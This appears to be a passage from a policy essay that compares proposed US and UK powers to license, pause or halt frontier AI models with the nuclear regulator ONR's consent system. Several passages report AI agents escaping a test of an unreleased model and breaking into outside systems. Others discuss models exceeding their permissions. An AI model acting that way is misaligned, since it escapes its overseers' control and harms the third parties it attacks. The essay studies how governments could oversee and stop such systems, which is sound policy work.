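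The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes furthest. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). This is the only introduced bill of the four with a true consent requirement. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes "model review processes" and penalties of up to 20 years in prison for violations.

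*Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, in The Standard, reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and last until the department was fully staffed. Whoever controlled the hiring would therefore control the length of the pause. A shortage of qualified people, which is an objection to consent in other proposals, would here prolong the pause for the whole industry.

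A fifth proposal was never published. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar drafted a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Thune, the Republican majority leader, told Axios that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). The negotiators disagreed about who would test the models, and the talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

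| Proposal | Power over a model | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Bars deployment if the developer avoids federal testing | In Senate Commerce Committee; sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Emergency order to suspend training, use or release | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Shutdown order after an incident | In House Homeland Security Committee |
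| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Pause, then federal approval before deployment | In committee in both houses |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Block on release, open to court challenge | No published text; talks stalled |

The bills lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and Lieu wants his passed before then. As of 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes to their bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats won both houses in November, with a 56–44 majority in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes. They would need two-thirds of each house to override a presidential veto. Cruz said in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that he still hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress.

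Trump is the main obstacle to giving a regulator this power. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to models with advanced cyber capabilities before other trusted partners receive them. It also states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The clause limits how officials can use the order, but Congress can still legislate. Even the voluntary version was contentious. Trump put off signing an earlier draft in May over fears for American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

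### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Reactor engineers know most of what can go wrong, and often roughly how frequently. When the operator of Hinkley Point B wanted to delay a shutdown, ONR could calculate how much more often one category of accident would happen. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for how often an AI model would exceed its permissions, so a safety case built around such a number would be falsely reassuring.

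But ONR judges much of what it examines without calculating a probability, including NNB GenCo's staffing, supervision of suppliers and internal challenge. It also accepted contested evidence about cracked graphite at Hunterston B, but permitted only short periods of operation, with inspections in between. An AI regulator could copy both practices, for example by consenting to a month of internal deployment and examining the logs before extending it. The comparison is sound for containment, security, monitoring and shutdown, where inspectors can test the equipment and the organisation, but weak for alignment.

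ONR can draw on decades of standards, while the AI field has a few years of company frameworks. But Britain's first nuclear inspectors also started work without most of the codes their successors use. Parliament passed the first nuclear licensing Act in 1959, two years after the Windscale reactor fire, and the standards developed partly because licensees had to justify themselves to inspectors. However, competitors could overtake an AI developer while it waited for consent, which was not a risk for the state electricity boards that owned Britain's power stations then.

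A reactor stays in one place, where inspectors can visit it. A model's weights can be copied to another country in hours, so a regulator can only act before that happens. But training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, which nobody can hide or move quickly.

However, few of those data centres are in the UK. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most frontier developers and their largest clusters are in the United States. A British requirement for consent before reinforcement learning starts would cover little training unless a company like the invented Larkfield appeared. Parliament could control the later stages of the design, which are internal use in British offices and release to British users. Control over training would depend mostly on the US government or on an agreement between governments. Sanders compares such an agreement to nuclear arms control under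 Reagan and Gorbachev, but critics usually reply that China would carry on while America paused.

The objection that affects developers most directly is delay. ONR advises licensees to allow about three months, and OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only weeks after its predecessor. Waiting three months for every version would leave the public using models the developer had already replaced.

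Reviews can overlap with training, as they did in Larkfield's timetable. The White House evidently thinks officials can learn something useful in 30 days or less. If every company has to wait equally long, their order also stays the same, except relative to companies outside the regulator's reach. Still, the regulator would have to sample less thoroughly than ONR does, or employ many more people.

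A consent system is a poor way to slow AI down for its own sake, which some supporters want because they think the whole field is moving too fast. ONR stops work until the evidence is good enough, and a licensee with good evidence can move as quickly as it likes. A regulator that refused sound safety cases to slow the industry could no longer claim to be judging safety. If Congress or Parliament wants to limit the pace, it can do so openly.

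AI is also easier to regulate than a reactor in some ways. Inspectors can attack a copy of the actual model thousands of times in a sealed sandbox, which nobody can do to a reactor. Refusing a model is cheaper than refusing the Flamanville vessel would have been, because the developer can train the model further. The threat of refusal is therefore more believable.

### Stopping without prior consent

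Many of the objections no longer apply if the government can halt dangerous work but developers don't need permission to proceed. Developers don't queue for approval, small companies have little extra paperwork, and the government has to justify each order. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both take this approach.

The weakness is timing. In OpenAI's replay of the July incident, the alert came more than 30 hours before the break-in. A government would have had to learn of the alert, understand it and issue an order within that time. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident. The bill probably would not have applied in July anyway, since it covers systems offered to outsiders and incidents outside structured testing. The agents escaped during a test of an unreleased model.

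The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use and training, but the secretary can issue an order only if there is an imminent catastrophic risk. Agents attacking one company may well fall short of that, so the order might not have been available until the harm was much worse.

As another alternative, Hawley's proposed law would hold developers liable when they design agents recklessly, and let prosecutors charge companies that know their agents can commit crimes and fail to build reasonable safeguards. He expects companies to take more care in training as a result. That seems likely for damage a company can afford, but liability works less well when the damage exceeds the company's assets or the company is a startup with little to lose. An injured business would also have to prove recklessness in a field with no agreed standard of good practice.

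An AI regulator could combine consent and intervention with lighter stops, as ONR does. The lighter stops would ease the staffing problem. If three-quarters of the 96 consents in the earlier example became email releases that each took one specialist two weeks, the regulator would need about 36 specialists instead of 130.

A halt power alone could back those lighter stops, much as ONR's primary powers back its derived ones. If the law required developers to write stop points into their procedures, a regulator could order a halt whenever a developer ignored one. Parliament might begin with this arrangement and require prior consent only for training with tools and for publishing weights, where a halt is most likely to come too late.

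### What evidence would change minds

The easiest question to study is whether reviewers can find faults. The AI Security Institute could plant known flaws in realistic safety cases and give them to several teams that had not seen them. If a team found 15 of 20 planted flaws, its true success rate would probably be between 51% and 91%. A result like that would answer much of the argument about missing standards, provided the teams also agreed on which cases to refuse. If they found only three, or contradicted one another, a consent would mean very little. The test would somewhat overstate the reviewers' ability, because it could include only flaws that somebody had already thought of.

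It is harder to establish how often AI systems make dangerous mistakes, because developers know about near misses that outsiders do not. Mandatory reports would help if they included blocked attempts and the total number of agent runs. A steady fall in the rate of dangerous mistakes as models became more capable would weaken the case for requiring a regulator's consent, and more escapes into outside systems would strengthen it.

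Supporters of a halt power could test it with an unannounced drill that starts with a staged alert inside a company and ends when the company's chips receive the government's order. If the drill took two hours, requiring prior consent would add little at many training stages, but if it took four days, the July agents would have finished before the order arrived.

Evidence on company pauses may arrive soon. Anthropic has to decide in January whether its security and alignment work justifies starting its next pre-training run. Extending the pause while a rival pulled ahead would count in favour of voluntary restraint, especially if Anthropic published what it was waiting for. Restarting on schedule would prove little either way, since the work might be finished.

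Testing the arguments about foreign competition and large firms would require records from after a law takes effect. Parliament could ask when each model reached users in Britain and in other countries, how many days each review kept chips idle, and how many new developers crossed the threshold. If releases came to Britain months late, or no newcomer ever applied, the critics would have been largely right. Before then, the voluntary American reviews could show how much officials learn in 30 days, if the US government published anything about them.

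Abuse of state power is the hardest risk to test for in advance, because a government may behave well until a company displeases it. Abuse would be easier to see if the regulator were independent and published its reasons, and if its decisions could be appealed in court. If consent were withheld even once from a company during a political dispute, without a technical reason that outsiders could check, that would be strong evidence against leaving the decision to ministers. It would be weaker evidence against giving the decision to an inspector as legally independent as the chief nuclear inspector.
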